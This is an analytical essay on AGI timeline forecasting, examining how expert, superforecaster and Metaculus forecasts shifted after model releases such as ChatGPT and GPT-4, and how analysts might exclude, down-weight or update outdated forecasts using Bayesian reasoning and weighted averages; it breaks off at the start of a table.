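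The eighth wave did include a question about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median participant considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by roughly 2057.

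These figures have no earlier counterpart, and they don't extend the AI Impacts series. The 2050 figure comes from a different set of experts, excludes physical work, and is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The sequence 2060, 2047, 2050 therefore isn't good evidence that experts shortened their timelines in 2023 and then lengthened them slightly by 2026.

A few people have published dated AGI forecasts more than once, and most of them moved in the same direction in each period. In 2023 and 2024 most brought their dates forward, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, did not. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, while Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group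 who revised their dates moved them earlier.

Each set of forecasts comes from one person, so the changes are revisions and not the result of different people answering. They are still weak evidence, because several of these people changed what they meant by AGI between forecasts, and people who publish repeated timelines follow AI unusually closely and read each other's work. The record does show that individuals revise in both directions, so the date in a pre-release forecast isn't always too late. Bringing every 2024 forecast forward to allow for 2025's releases would have moved most of this group's forecasts in the wrong direction.

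### Why distant dates moved further than near ones

The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Thirty-two of these questions were identical in both years. The forecast dates for those tasks moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. If researchers had concluded that AI was progressing much faster, one might expect the task dates to have moved along with the date for HLMI.

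Much of the contrast with HLMI arises because HLMI was much further away than most of the tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both cuts of about 35%. In 2023, respondents thought 33 of the survey's 39 tasks were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years. If a task was six years away in 2022 and its forecast then moved one calendar year earlier, it would be four years away in 2023, so its wait would have shrunk by a third. For a task ten years away, the wait would have shrunk by a fifth. Proportionally, the tasks therefore moved somewhat less than HLMI, but the difference was much smaller than thirteenfold.

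The shape of the combined forecasts also exaggerates changes in distant dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found wide disagreement. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years, but 15% said seven years or less and another 15% said 50 or more. Averaging such different views produces a probability curve that rises very slowly in later years. For HLMI, it reaches 50% in 2047 but doesn't reach 80% until 2110. For FAOL, it takes more than 700 years to get from 50% to 80%.

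When a curve is that flat, a small rise in probability moves the 50% date by many years. In 2022 the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between the 2023 curve's 50% and 80% points gives about 56% for the same year, and the true figure is probably somewhat higher because the curve climbs fastest at the start. The 13-year change may therefore reflect a real but modest rise in the chance of HLMI by 2060, from 50% to around 60%.

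The subject matter of the tasks also affected how much forecasts changed. AI Impacts wrote many of the questions for its 2016 survey, and they cover Starcraft, Angry Birds, poker and assembling LEGO, where a chatbot's success is not much evidence of progress. Grace and colleagues tested each task for a change in forecasts among respondents who had named years for given probabilities. Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed by more than chance would easily explain, and all seven moved earlier. The expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by about six years, and the wait for it to give good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by about five. Forecasts for laundry and LEGO hardly moved. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if people were responding to better language models, except that one of the seven tasks was a robot outrunning the fastest humans over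 five kilometers.

Respondents may not have worked out their dates for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from specific abilities. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, found no significant correlation between how soon researchers expected individual milestones and how soon they expected HLMI. If the 2022 and 2023 respondents answered in the same way, a change in their general sense of how fast AI was moving could have shifted their HLMI dates by many years without much effect on their forecasts for particular tasks.

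## When a release makes an earlier forecast out of date

A forecaster who predicted in 2021 when AGI would arrive presumably expected language models to improve on GPT-3, had some idea of how much and how soon, and chose a date that already allowed for that progress. If a later release only matches those expectations, moving the date earlier because of it counts the same progress twice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a release should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI comes early, say by 2040, and a 70% chance that it comes later or never. A company then releases an impressive model. The release affects the forecast only through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the release if AGI comes early divided by its probability if AGI comes later or never. If the forecaster put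 those probabilities at 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2. Multiplying the old odds of early AGI, 3 to 7, by 2 gives 6 to 7, or a probability of 46%.

The table sets that case beside two others, all invented and all starting from 30%.

| Chance of release if AGI is early | Chance of release if AGI is late | Likelihood ratio | Overall chance of release | Early AGI, given the release | Early AGI, given no release |
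|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 52% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 12.5% | 72% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 30% | 30% |

The release in the bottom row is the most surprising of the three, since the forecaster gave it only a 5% chance, but it doesn't change the forecast. However improbable a release was overall, it matters to the forecast only if it was more probable in one world than in the other. Suppose a company that normally sells its models to programmers puts one on the web for free. If that came down to a marketing decision, it could astonish a forecaster without being evidence about when AGI will arrive.

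It is easy to forget the right-hand column, which shows the forecast if the release doesn't come. In the top row, that forecast drops from 30% to 12.5%, and the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to 30%. GPT-4's absence in 2021 may have moved the Metaculus forecasts in this way. A disappointing release can have the same effect as a missing one. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged very short timelines, under three years, to be about half as likely as before, given GPT-5 and the year's other evidence.

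### Releases that everyone expected

The chance of early AGI after a release can't exceed the old chance of early AGI divided by the chance of the release:

P(early | release) ≤ P(early) / P(release)

A release that a forecaster already expected can raise their probability of early AGI only slightly, because early AGI and the release can't be more likely to happen together than early AGI is to happen at all. A forecaster who gave early AGI a 30% chance and the release a 90% chance can rise to at most 33% once the release happens. If it doesn't happen, the forecast can change much more, falling from 30% to zero if the forecaster thought early AGI was impossible without the release.

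Carlsmith, whose report on AI catastrophe the Good Judgment superforecasters reviewed, stated this limit more generally in a 2023 essay. A coherent person should give at most a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will later grow x-fold. For example, they should give at most a 50% chance that it will double and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander (2024) made a similar case for small revisions, using the example of pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. He imagined someone who considers two theories equally likely, one giving a 33% chance of such a pandemic per decade and the other 10%. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak would raise this person's estimate for the next decade from about 21% to 27.5%. The change is modest for such dramatic news because both theories allowed for a leak.

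Real forecasters often revise their estimates by more than this. Carlsmith knew about scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it, and expected language models to improve fast. But Carlsmith was still shocked when trying the newest ones. Carlsmith thinks this happened because future AI had seemed abstract, so believing in it intellectually had too little effect on the estimates.

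Carlsmith's example is about the risk of catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to timelines. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which implies 42% today. But when asked today, before seeing such a model, they say 10%. An event they considered 80% likely could coherently raise that estimate to at most 12.5%, yet they jump to 50% when GPT-6 turns out as expected.

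A jump like that suggests that the earlier number misrepresented what its author already believed when making the forecast, and that the release only exposed the error. Carlsmith found such an error without the help of a release. The report had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies only about an 8% risk of catastrophe if the technology arrives. Soon after publishing the report, Carlsmith concluded that 8% was much too low.

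The later estimate could also be the mistaken one. Someone afraid of flying can predict that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith calls the choice between the earlier and later self a judgment call and mostly sides with the later self, who has seen more. That seems reasonable for someone who has spent weeks with a new model, but less so for someone who answers a survey in the week of the launch.

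### What each forecaster already knew

People can know different things on the same date, so the same release can have a different likelihood ratio for each of them. OpenAI's staff are the extreme case. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how they predicted some of the model's results before it finished training. They trained much smaller models in the same way, fitted a curve relating computing power to error in predicting the next word, and extended it to GPT-4. The prediction was very accurate, although none of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. A similar method predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

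Anyone who had seen those predictions learned little from the corresponding scores in March 2023. But even insiders could learn something from the release. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of programming problems, and OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

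In April 2022, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people with short timelines. In the weeks after ChatGPT came out, Barnett announced a substantial change of view in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022). The new median for transformative AI was about 2047, where "transformative" meant that the world economy grows by more than 30% in a year or something comparably significant happens. Barnett had thought language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the result, but experience with ChatGPT and other models suggested that this obstacle was much weaker.

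Barnett added that the change reflected "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than major new abilities in GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind ChatGPT. Barnett told a reader about trying several of the earlier models without ever learning to prompt them well. Their dialogue was often incoherent. ChatGPT needed no such skill, and it affected Barnett more than almost any other language model had. The release therefore mattered a lot to Barnett's forecast, even though Barnett thought the underlying abilities were mostly old.

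One reader who replied to Barnett kept their earlier median of between 2032 and 2042 after seeing ChatGPT, though it made them more worried about AI risk. A cutoff at ChatGPT's release would treat both people's earlier forecasts the same way, even though only Barnett's had gone out of date.

ChatGPT was only one of Barnett's reasons. Barnett had also built a timelines model with a median of 2037, had come to expect shorter delays from regulation, and had noticed almost everyone else moving toward earlier dates. That last reason is a problem when forecasts are averaged. If ten people shorten their timelines after a release and an eleventh does so partly because they did, the average gives the release too much weight.

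Ajeya Cotra's revision shows that a forecast can move by about ten years with no release to explain it. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide, and when someone could afford that much. Its median was about 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median to about 2040, and Cotra's entry in Epoch AI's pool uses the updated forecast. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, shared the new estimate on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT was released.

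Cotra attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation. The first reason listed was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker can. By 2022, automating most of machine learning research seemed enough, since that would speed up the development of everything else. Cotra also corrected the report's starting figure for computing power per dollar, which was nearly ten times too low for 2020. Recent AI progress played a smaller part. Larger models had kept improving when they might have stalled, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

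In the same period, Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The odds went from 15:85 to 35:65, so the events of those two years and Cotra's own thinking had a combined likelihood ratio of about 3. Nobody could work out the ratio for any one release from that figure. The change came mostly from Cotra's thinking, but an analyst who saw only the two dates might easily attribute it to the models, because GPT-3 launched at the start of the period and Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato came out near the end.

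Chinchilla moved people's AGI forecasts in opposite directions. Cotra's report set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, then estimated how much training data it would need. It assumed that a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. Chinchilla implied ten times as much, which makes a brain-sized model more expensive to train and AGI later. A reader of Cotra's post found this baffling, since a cheaper way of getting the same performance ought to bring AGI closer. Another reader replied that forecasters should shorten their timelines if they expect AGI at a certain level of performance, but lengthen them if they expect it at a certain model size. An analyst who doesn't know which of these an old forecast assumed can't tell whether to move its date earlier or later.

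### Publicity or capability

Barnett's remark about ignorance is part of a wider dispute about ChatGPT. Five days after the launch, Leong (2022) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers follow AI closely, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* Peter Wildeford replied that GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, with more effort, and that the main novelty was an easier interface. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agreed and thought the big difference was public attention. Leong's own estimate had hardly changed, although short timelines had started to feel "a lot more real".

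Test scores mostly support them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the best language model from any other organization that had no special training for the test. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Best outside model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 70.7 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| Grade-school science | 85.2 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 58.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
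| Reading comprehension and arithmetic | 70.8 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| Python programming | 26.2 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

GPT-3.5 matched or trailed the best outside model on every row except programming. On the 57-subject test, it was only 2.5 points ahead of Chinchilla, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training, scored higher, at 75.2. A researcher who had followed these papers had little reason to revise a forecast because of GPT-3.5's general knowledge. GPT-4 led on every row, often by a wide margin, though its mathematics score is inflated because OpenAI had included part of that test's practice material in its training data. Of the two releases, GPT-4 was more plausibly a shock of capability.

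Publicity isn't the whole explanation, since the model did improve a little. A participant in Leong's discussion had run a trivia test on a close relative of ChatGPT, released days before ChatGPT, and found that it did slightly better than its predecessor. Casual comparisons are less reliable. One of Barnett's readers asked whether a window would still break if only one of two boys threw a rock at it, and reported that an older model gave nonsensical answers about half the time while ChatGPT answered well. When another reader later asked the older model the same question, it answered correctly.

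A better objection to the publicity view is that wide use is itself evidence about AGI timelines. Four months before ChatGPT, Cotra counted the lack of popular commercial products as evidence for longer timelines, reasoning that either language models were less impressive than they seemed or making them useful was harder than expected. Cotra had in mind assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked more than the ones then on sale. A forecaster who lengthened timelines because such products were missing must shorten them when the products arrive.

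One of Cotra's readers suggested that large companies were withholding language models because they feared harm and bad press. If so, the lack of products was never much evidence about the technology, because nobody had had a proper chance to use it. Enthusiasm after a public launch would be more informative than that earlier lack of products. But Cotra was asking for value "beyond novelty", which heavy use of a free chatbot in its first week doesn't establish.

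Popularity can also directly affect when AGI arrives. Cotra expected profitable applications to attract more investment in hardware and research than past trends implied, which would speed up progress. A hit product could therefore bring AGI forward even if it contained no technical advance. It could also provoke regulation, which Barnett expected to delay AGI by three to ten years. Both effects were hard to judge five days after the launch, so Wildeford and Miller could have been right about the model and still had reason to revise their forecasts a few months later.

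The importance of the release also depended on what was being forecast. Miller barely changed the timeline for AGI but shortened the one for narrower AI that would upset whole professions, because students could now hand in passable written work they hadn't done themselves. Someone forecasting AI's effect on schools should have treated ChatGPT as a major event. For AGI, the scores and early reactions suggest that its likelihood ratio was close to 1 for people who already knew the research and well above 1 for people like Barnett who had underestimated it.

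### Signs that a forecast is out of date

A forecast is most clearly out of date when its written rationale assumes something now known to be false. Cotra's 2020 report is a good example because it stated its assumptions as numbers. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it came close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a nearly fourfold gain and a gain of more than 240-fold. Cotra had warned in the report that this part of the model had the least research behind it. A reader can correct that number and keep the rest of the model, which is impossible when a forecast gives only a date.

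Forecasts with explicit assumptions can go out of date quickly. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo changed four parameters of a model and moved the expected arrival of an AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Five days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which arguably made some of the new parameters wrong. Sometimes forecasters correct an assumption themselves, as in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Its author had expected AI to progress a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to progress considerably faster. Any earlier date that relied on the slower pace should be rechecked.

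A second sign is that the forecaster gave a low probability to something that then happened, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did with several test results. By itself this shows only that the forecaster was surprised, and surprise can be irrelevant, as in the bottom row of the first table. But Alexander makes exceptions to the advice about small revisions, and big surprises in AI often fall under them. The exceptions include events that reveal a deeper flaw in someone's model and events that person thought nearly impossible.

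Suppose the 30% forecaster is 90% confident in their general picture of AI progress. If the picture is right, early AGI has a 25% chance, and a certain release has a 5% chance whether AGI is early or late. If the picture is wrong, early AGI has a 75% chance and the release has a 50% chance. The overall forecast for early AGI is still 30%. When the release happens, the chance that the picture is wrong rises from 10% to 53%, and the forecast for early AGI rises to 51%. The forecast changes because the release is evidence that the picture is wrong, even though the release would not affect the forecast if the picture were right.

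Checking for either sign requires more than the forecast's date. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave no rationale, and no probability for a product like ChatGPT. Applying a likelihood ratio to one of their forecasts therefore means guessing what the respondent expected in the summer of 2022, which could be anything from Barnett's view of language models to an OpenAI engineer's.

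## Leaving earlier forecasts out or giving them less weight

An analyst who can't tell what each survey respondent expected can still decide how far to trust the respondents as a group, and can exclude their forecasts or give them less weight. These two methods differ only in degree. If w is the share of the aggregate that comes from pre-release forecasts, exclusion sets w to zero, and down-weighting sets it between zero and the share those forecasts would have if every respondent counted equally.

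### The weight with the smallest expected error

Suppose an analyst combines the mean date from pre-release forecasts with the mean date from newer ones, giving weight w to the old mean and 1 − w to the new one. Assume for now that the newer forecasts are right on average and the older ones are d years too late on average, so d is the old group's bias. Each mean also depends on chance, including who happened to answer. The variances of the old and new means, V1 and V2, measure how widely each mean would scatter if the analyst could rerun the exercise many times. The covariance of the two means, C, is positive if chance tends to move them in the same direction.

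The expected squared error of the aggregate is then

w²(V1 + d²) + (1 − w)²V2 + 2w(1 − w)C

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

w = (V2 − C) / (V1 + V2 − 2C + d²)

Statisticians use the same formula to combine a small randomized trial with a larger but less trustworthy observational dataset. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) traces weighted averages of this kind back to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on forecasting.

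Suppose 80 people forecast before a release and 20 different people forecast after it. Their errors are independent, and each group's dates have a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance of a group's mean is 100 divided by the number of people, so V1 is 1.25 and V2 is 5. With no bias, the old group's weight, w, is 5/6.25, or 0.80, the same as counting everyone equally. If the old group's dates are 5 years too late, w falls to 0.16. If they are 13 years too late, which is how far the researchers' HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, w is about 0.03.

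Assuming independent errors is unrealistic, because people who forecast at the same time read the same news and overlook the same things. Averaging a group's forecasts can't remove an error that all its members share. If each group also has a shared error with a standard deviation of 4 years, independent of the other group's, this adds a variance of 16 to both V1 and V2. The new group's mean is then much less precise, so the old forecasts are more useful. The best weight on them rises to about 0.33 for a 5-year bias and 0.10 for a 13-year bias.

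The table gives the typical error in years (the square root of the expected squared error) under three policies.

| Errors | Old group's bias | Best w | Error at best w | Error if old forecasts are excluded | Error if all 100 people count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 5 years | 0.16 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Independent | 13 years | 0.03 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
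| Shared within each group | 0 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Shared within each group | 5 years | 0.33 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Shared within each group | 13 years | 0.10 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the bias is large, excluding the old forecasts adds very little error, while weighting all forecasts equally adds a great deal. With no bias and independent errors, exclusion more than doubles the error. The error curve is symmetrical around its lowest point, so any weight between zero and twice the best weight gives a smaller error than exclusion. With a 5-year bias and shared errors, any positive weight below about 0.66 therefore improves on exclusion. With a 13-year bias and independent errors, that limit is below 0.06, so a guessed weight could easily do worse than exclusion.

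An error common to both groups does not affect the weights. For example, forecasters before and after the release might all underestimate how hard robotics is. If that error has variance s², it adds s² to each of V1, V2 and C, and these additions cancel in both the numerator, V2 − C, and the denominator, V1 + V2 − 2C. The aggregate contains the entire common error however the analyst divides the weight, because the shares add up to one.

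This matters for real pools of forecasts, because forecasters often read each other's work. A reader of *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), the forum announcement of Epoch AI's review, wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, and assumed that Metaculus users had already taken several of the other forecasts into account. If old and new forecasts rely on the same sources to the same extent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but that is no reason to prefer either group.

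### Estimating the bias

The formula requires a value for d, but nobody can measure how late a forecast of AGI is until AGI arrives. The gap between the old mean and the new one could be used as an estimate, but it includes the chance errors of both groups. In the example, the gap's standard deviation is 2.5 years with independent errors and 6.2 years with shared ones. With shared errors, the mean of an unbiased old group could easily be six years later than that of the new group. Oberst and colleagues point out that, for independent groups, estimating the bias this way is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity from the new data alone.

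A mistaken estimate of the bias can change the weight a lot. With independent errors and no real bias, a chance gap of 2.5 years would cut w from 0.80 to 0.40. Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods that estimate the bias from the gap. One of them pools the two sources unless a statistical test finds a difference, in which case it drops the suspect source. No method that estimates the bias from the gap can beat the trusted source alone at every level of bias. In a simulation with two equally noisy sources, their own method helped as long as the bias was less than about twice the standard error of either source. Most of the methods did worst when the bias was three to five times the standard error, which is large enough to hurt but still hard to detect.

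Noise is the smaller problem for the two AI Impacts surveys, since the HLMI date changed by far too much for sampling error to explain. The larger problem is that the gap between the surveys equals the older group's bias only if the newer group is unbiased. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) uses the same kind of weighting for trials that the pandemic disrupted, but it treats the older data as unbiased and the data collected during the pandemic as suspect. A shock between two sets of data doesn't show which set is wrong. People who forecast AI after a release have seen more than those who forecast before it, which is a good reason to trust them more, but not to assume they have no bias.

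If the new mean is itself e years too late and the gap between the groups is g years, the best weight becomes

w = (V2 − C − g·e) / (V1 + V2 − 2C + g²)

In the example with independent errors, if the old group's date is 13 years later than the new group's and the new group is exactly right, the old group's weight, w, is 0.03. If the new group is 3 years too early, the old group is only 10 years too late, and w rises to 0.25. If the new group is 3 years too late, w is negative, so the best estimate is earlier than either group's date. Most analysts would not use a negative weight and would exclude the old forecasts instead.

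Forecasts made after a major release can be more accurate than earlier ones and still be too late. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, and those surveyed in 2023 said 2025. It judges that AI could perhaps already do this in 2023, and definitely could by 2024.

Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts beats one with carefully estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, accept that estimation error explains much of it, and that structural breaks add to the problem by making weights fitted to old data invalid. But they also argue that simple averages look good partly because researchers have usually screened out the poor forecasts first. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can make a simple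 average much less accurate. A survey whose predicted dates are a decade too late is a poor forecast in this sense, so the puzzle supports using rough, round weights more than it supports using equal ones.

### The superforecasters of 2022

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has argued for putting little weight on superforecasters' estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2047, according to *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025), the first version of the 80,000 Hours review. That date was much later than those of the other groups Todd considered.

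One of Todd's reasons is that the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their timelines. His other reasons concern the forecasters themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that they knew less about AI than specialists did, and that some of their predictions about the growth of training compute had already proved wrong. They had also earned their reputation by forecasting near-term political questions, and that skill may not carry over to a new technology decades away.

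If the same superforecasters answered again tomorrow, their forecasts would no longer be out of date, but the doubts about their expertise would remain. An analyst who excludes their forecasts because they predate ChatGPT should therefore include the updated ones. If the reason is lack of expertise, the analyst doesn't need to mention ChatGPT.

The age of the forecasts can't explain why the superforecasters differed from other people who forecast at the same time. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts in the same tournament had seen ChatGPT, yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, 14 years later than the experts'. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and Hadshar gives medians of 20.5% for the superforecasters and 45.5% for the experts. The gap with Metaculus was larger. The superforecasters expected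 advanced AI 20 years later than Metaculus users expected strong AGI, which Hadshar describes as a harder milestone, though 80,000 Hours treats the tournament's definition as the same as Metaculus's.

Fresh information didn't remove this kind of disagreement either. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release, with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But their median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future were 2450 for the sceptics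 and 2045 for the worried group.

The organizers recruited people for their opposing views, so the project can't show how a typical superforecaster responded to GPT-4. It does show that a superforecaster and a specialist can disagree by four centuries even when both are up to date. If an old survey has such a gap, a new survey would probably have one too.

Later forecasts still give Todd's staleness argument some support. Samotsvety's members, who also have strong records, became much more bullish between September 2022 and January 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century, even though the target looks harder than the tournament's. That was three years earlier than the panel's experts, so superforecasters may no longer be the more conservative group. The comparison with the tournament is loose because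 the people and questions changed, but it would be odd to treat the tournament's 2060 as superforecasters' current view.

How outdated a forecast is also depends on the year it is about. Between Samotsvety's two rounds, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 rose 8 points, from 73% to 81%, while its estimate for late 2042 rose about 20 points. Giving earlier forecasts the same weight for every target year would therefore discount the distant ones too much or the nearer ones too little.

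Todd puts "some weight on all the groups", including the superforecasters. This seems right for a forecast that is probably out of date but comes from people with a perspective the other groups lack.

### Objections to exclusion

Leaving out old forecasts shrinks the sample, from 100 people to 20 in the example above. The usual reply is that a large sample reduces chance error but not bias. A test on real questions also suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) compared ways of combining forecasts on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with an average of 893 forecasts each. The median of the most recent 20% of forecasts had an average squared error of 0.143, the same as the median of all forecasts. Gradually reducing the weight of older forecasts gave a slightly worse error of 0.151.

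So discarding most of the sample made little difference. Hassoun and colleagues got a better result, 0.137, by looking for moments when the distribution of forecasts changed. Their method weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the latest such change, so old forecasts lose most of their influence only when opinion has shifted. The questions stayed open for only 145 days on average, so the results are a rough guide at best to forecasts about AGI. Practitioners also combine the two treatments. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a system that kept only the newest 40% of forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older ones among them.

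Leaving out earlier forecasts can also make the sample less varied. Todd thinks that Metaculus users and Samotsvety's members are unusually interested in AI, and that company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate. Without the 2022 superforecasters, the review would have no practiced forecasters from outside these groups. Their absence matters most when an analyst averages dates, because variety has a drawback when averaging probabilities. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that averaging more varied probabilities tends to produce an underconfident result. It would be better to ask similar people again, but until somebody does, giving the old answers a small weight preserves some of the variety.

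Another objection is that people who forecast just after a release may overreact to it, and some evidence supports this. On several of their questions, Hassoun and colleagues saw the crowd make exaggerated moves in the wrong direction, perhaps because it was responding to news that contained little information. After GPT-4, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was January 2026, which turned out to be too early. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. An analyst who kept only the newest forecasts in early 2025 would have relied on dates that the forecasters soon revised.

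Old forecasts can offset an overreaction to a release, as the rise in w from 0.03 to 0.25 illustrates. But they do so by accident, since the earlier forecasters gave later dates because they lacked information, not because they judged the release more soberly. Asking the new forecasters again a few months later would be a better check.

The most awkward objection is that analysts can use a forecast's age as an excuse to dismiss it. Someone with short timelines can call every forecast that predicts a late date outdated and keep those that predict early dates, however old they are. Todd's review mostly avoids this. It lists the same weaknesses for Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast, which predicted an early date, as for the superforecasters' forecast, which predicted a late one. Todd also remarks that the researchers surveyed in 2023 would probably have given earlier dates by 2025. Analysts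 can guard against this bias by choosing a rule before they look at the predicted dates, applying it to every forecast, and publishing the aggregate with and without the excluded forecasts.

### Trust and date in Epoch AI's weights

Epoch AI's pool is a useful test because it contains four forecasts from before ChatGPT and one from after. The newest forecast, Samotsvety's, had the largest weight, and the two with the least weight were among the oldest, so the weighting may appear to be based on recency.

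None of the reasons that the eight people at Epoch AI gave for their weights concerned the age of the forecasts. Most of them knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and trusted their forecasting ability. They disagreed more about the AI Impacts survey, which they gave weights from 0.01 to 0.18, partly because they rated its methods differently. Those who liked Cotra's computing-power model tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast too.

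The timing supports the same conclusion. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) first published *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* on 17 January, four days before Samotsvety met to make its new forecast. Epoch AI's staff therefore presumably chose their weights with Samotsvety's September forecast in mind, which was older than the October Metaculus reading. Date affected the pool because Epoch AI asked Samotsvety for an update, but there is no sign that it affected the weights.

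Excluding every forecast from before ChatGPT would have left only Samotsvety's. The results of several ways of treating the earlier forecasts can be calculated from Epoch AI's figures, using its method of averaging odds.

| Treatment | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published weights | 57% |
| Weights of the four older forecasts halved | 58% |
| All four older forecasts excluded | 60% |
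| Only Karnofsky and AI Impacts excluded | 61% |

Full exclusion would also have moved the median only from 2045 to 2043. The change is small because Metaculus and Cotra already had early dates before ChatGPT came out, so the old forecasts in this pool were not late as a group. Dropping only the two sources with the latest dates (bottom row) gives a higher result than Samotsvety's forecast alone, even though Samotsvety's is the only one made after the release.

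Samotsvety's own average for 2050 was 63%. Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers before combining them, which alone lowered the figure to 60%. Excluding all four older forecasts changed the figure by just as much.

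## Bringing earlier forecasts up to date

An analyst can adjust an old forecast itself rather than exclude it or give it less weight. The analyst can apply a likelihood ratio for the release, shift the forecast by as much as other people shifted theirs afterward, rerun the model behind it, or ask the author for a new one.

### Applying a likelihood ratio

To update a single probability, the analyst multiplies the forecaster's old odds by the release's likelihood ratio. A forecast spread over many dates needs more than one ratio, because a release may be more likely if AGI comes in 2030, for example, than if it comes in 2045. The analyst divides the future into periods and estimates how probable the release was if AGI arrives in each. The analyst then multiplies each estimate by the old probability for that period and rescales the products to add up to 100%, which gives the new forecast.

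| AGI arrives | Old probability | Chance of the release | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
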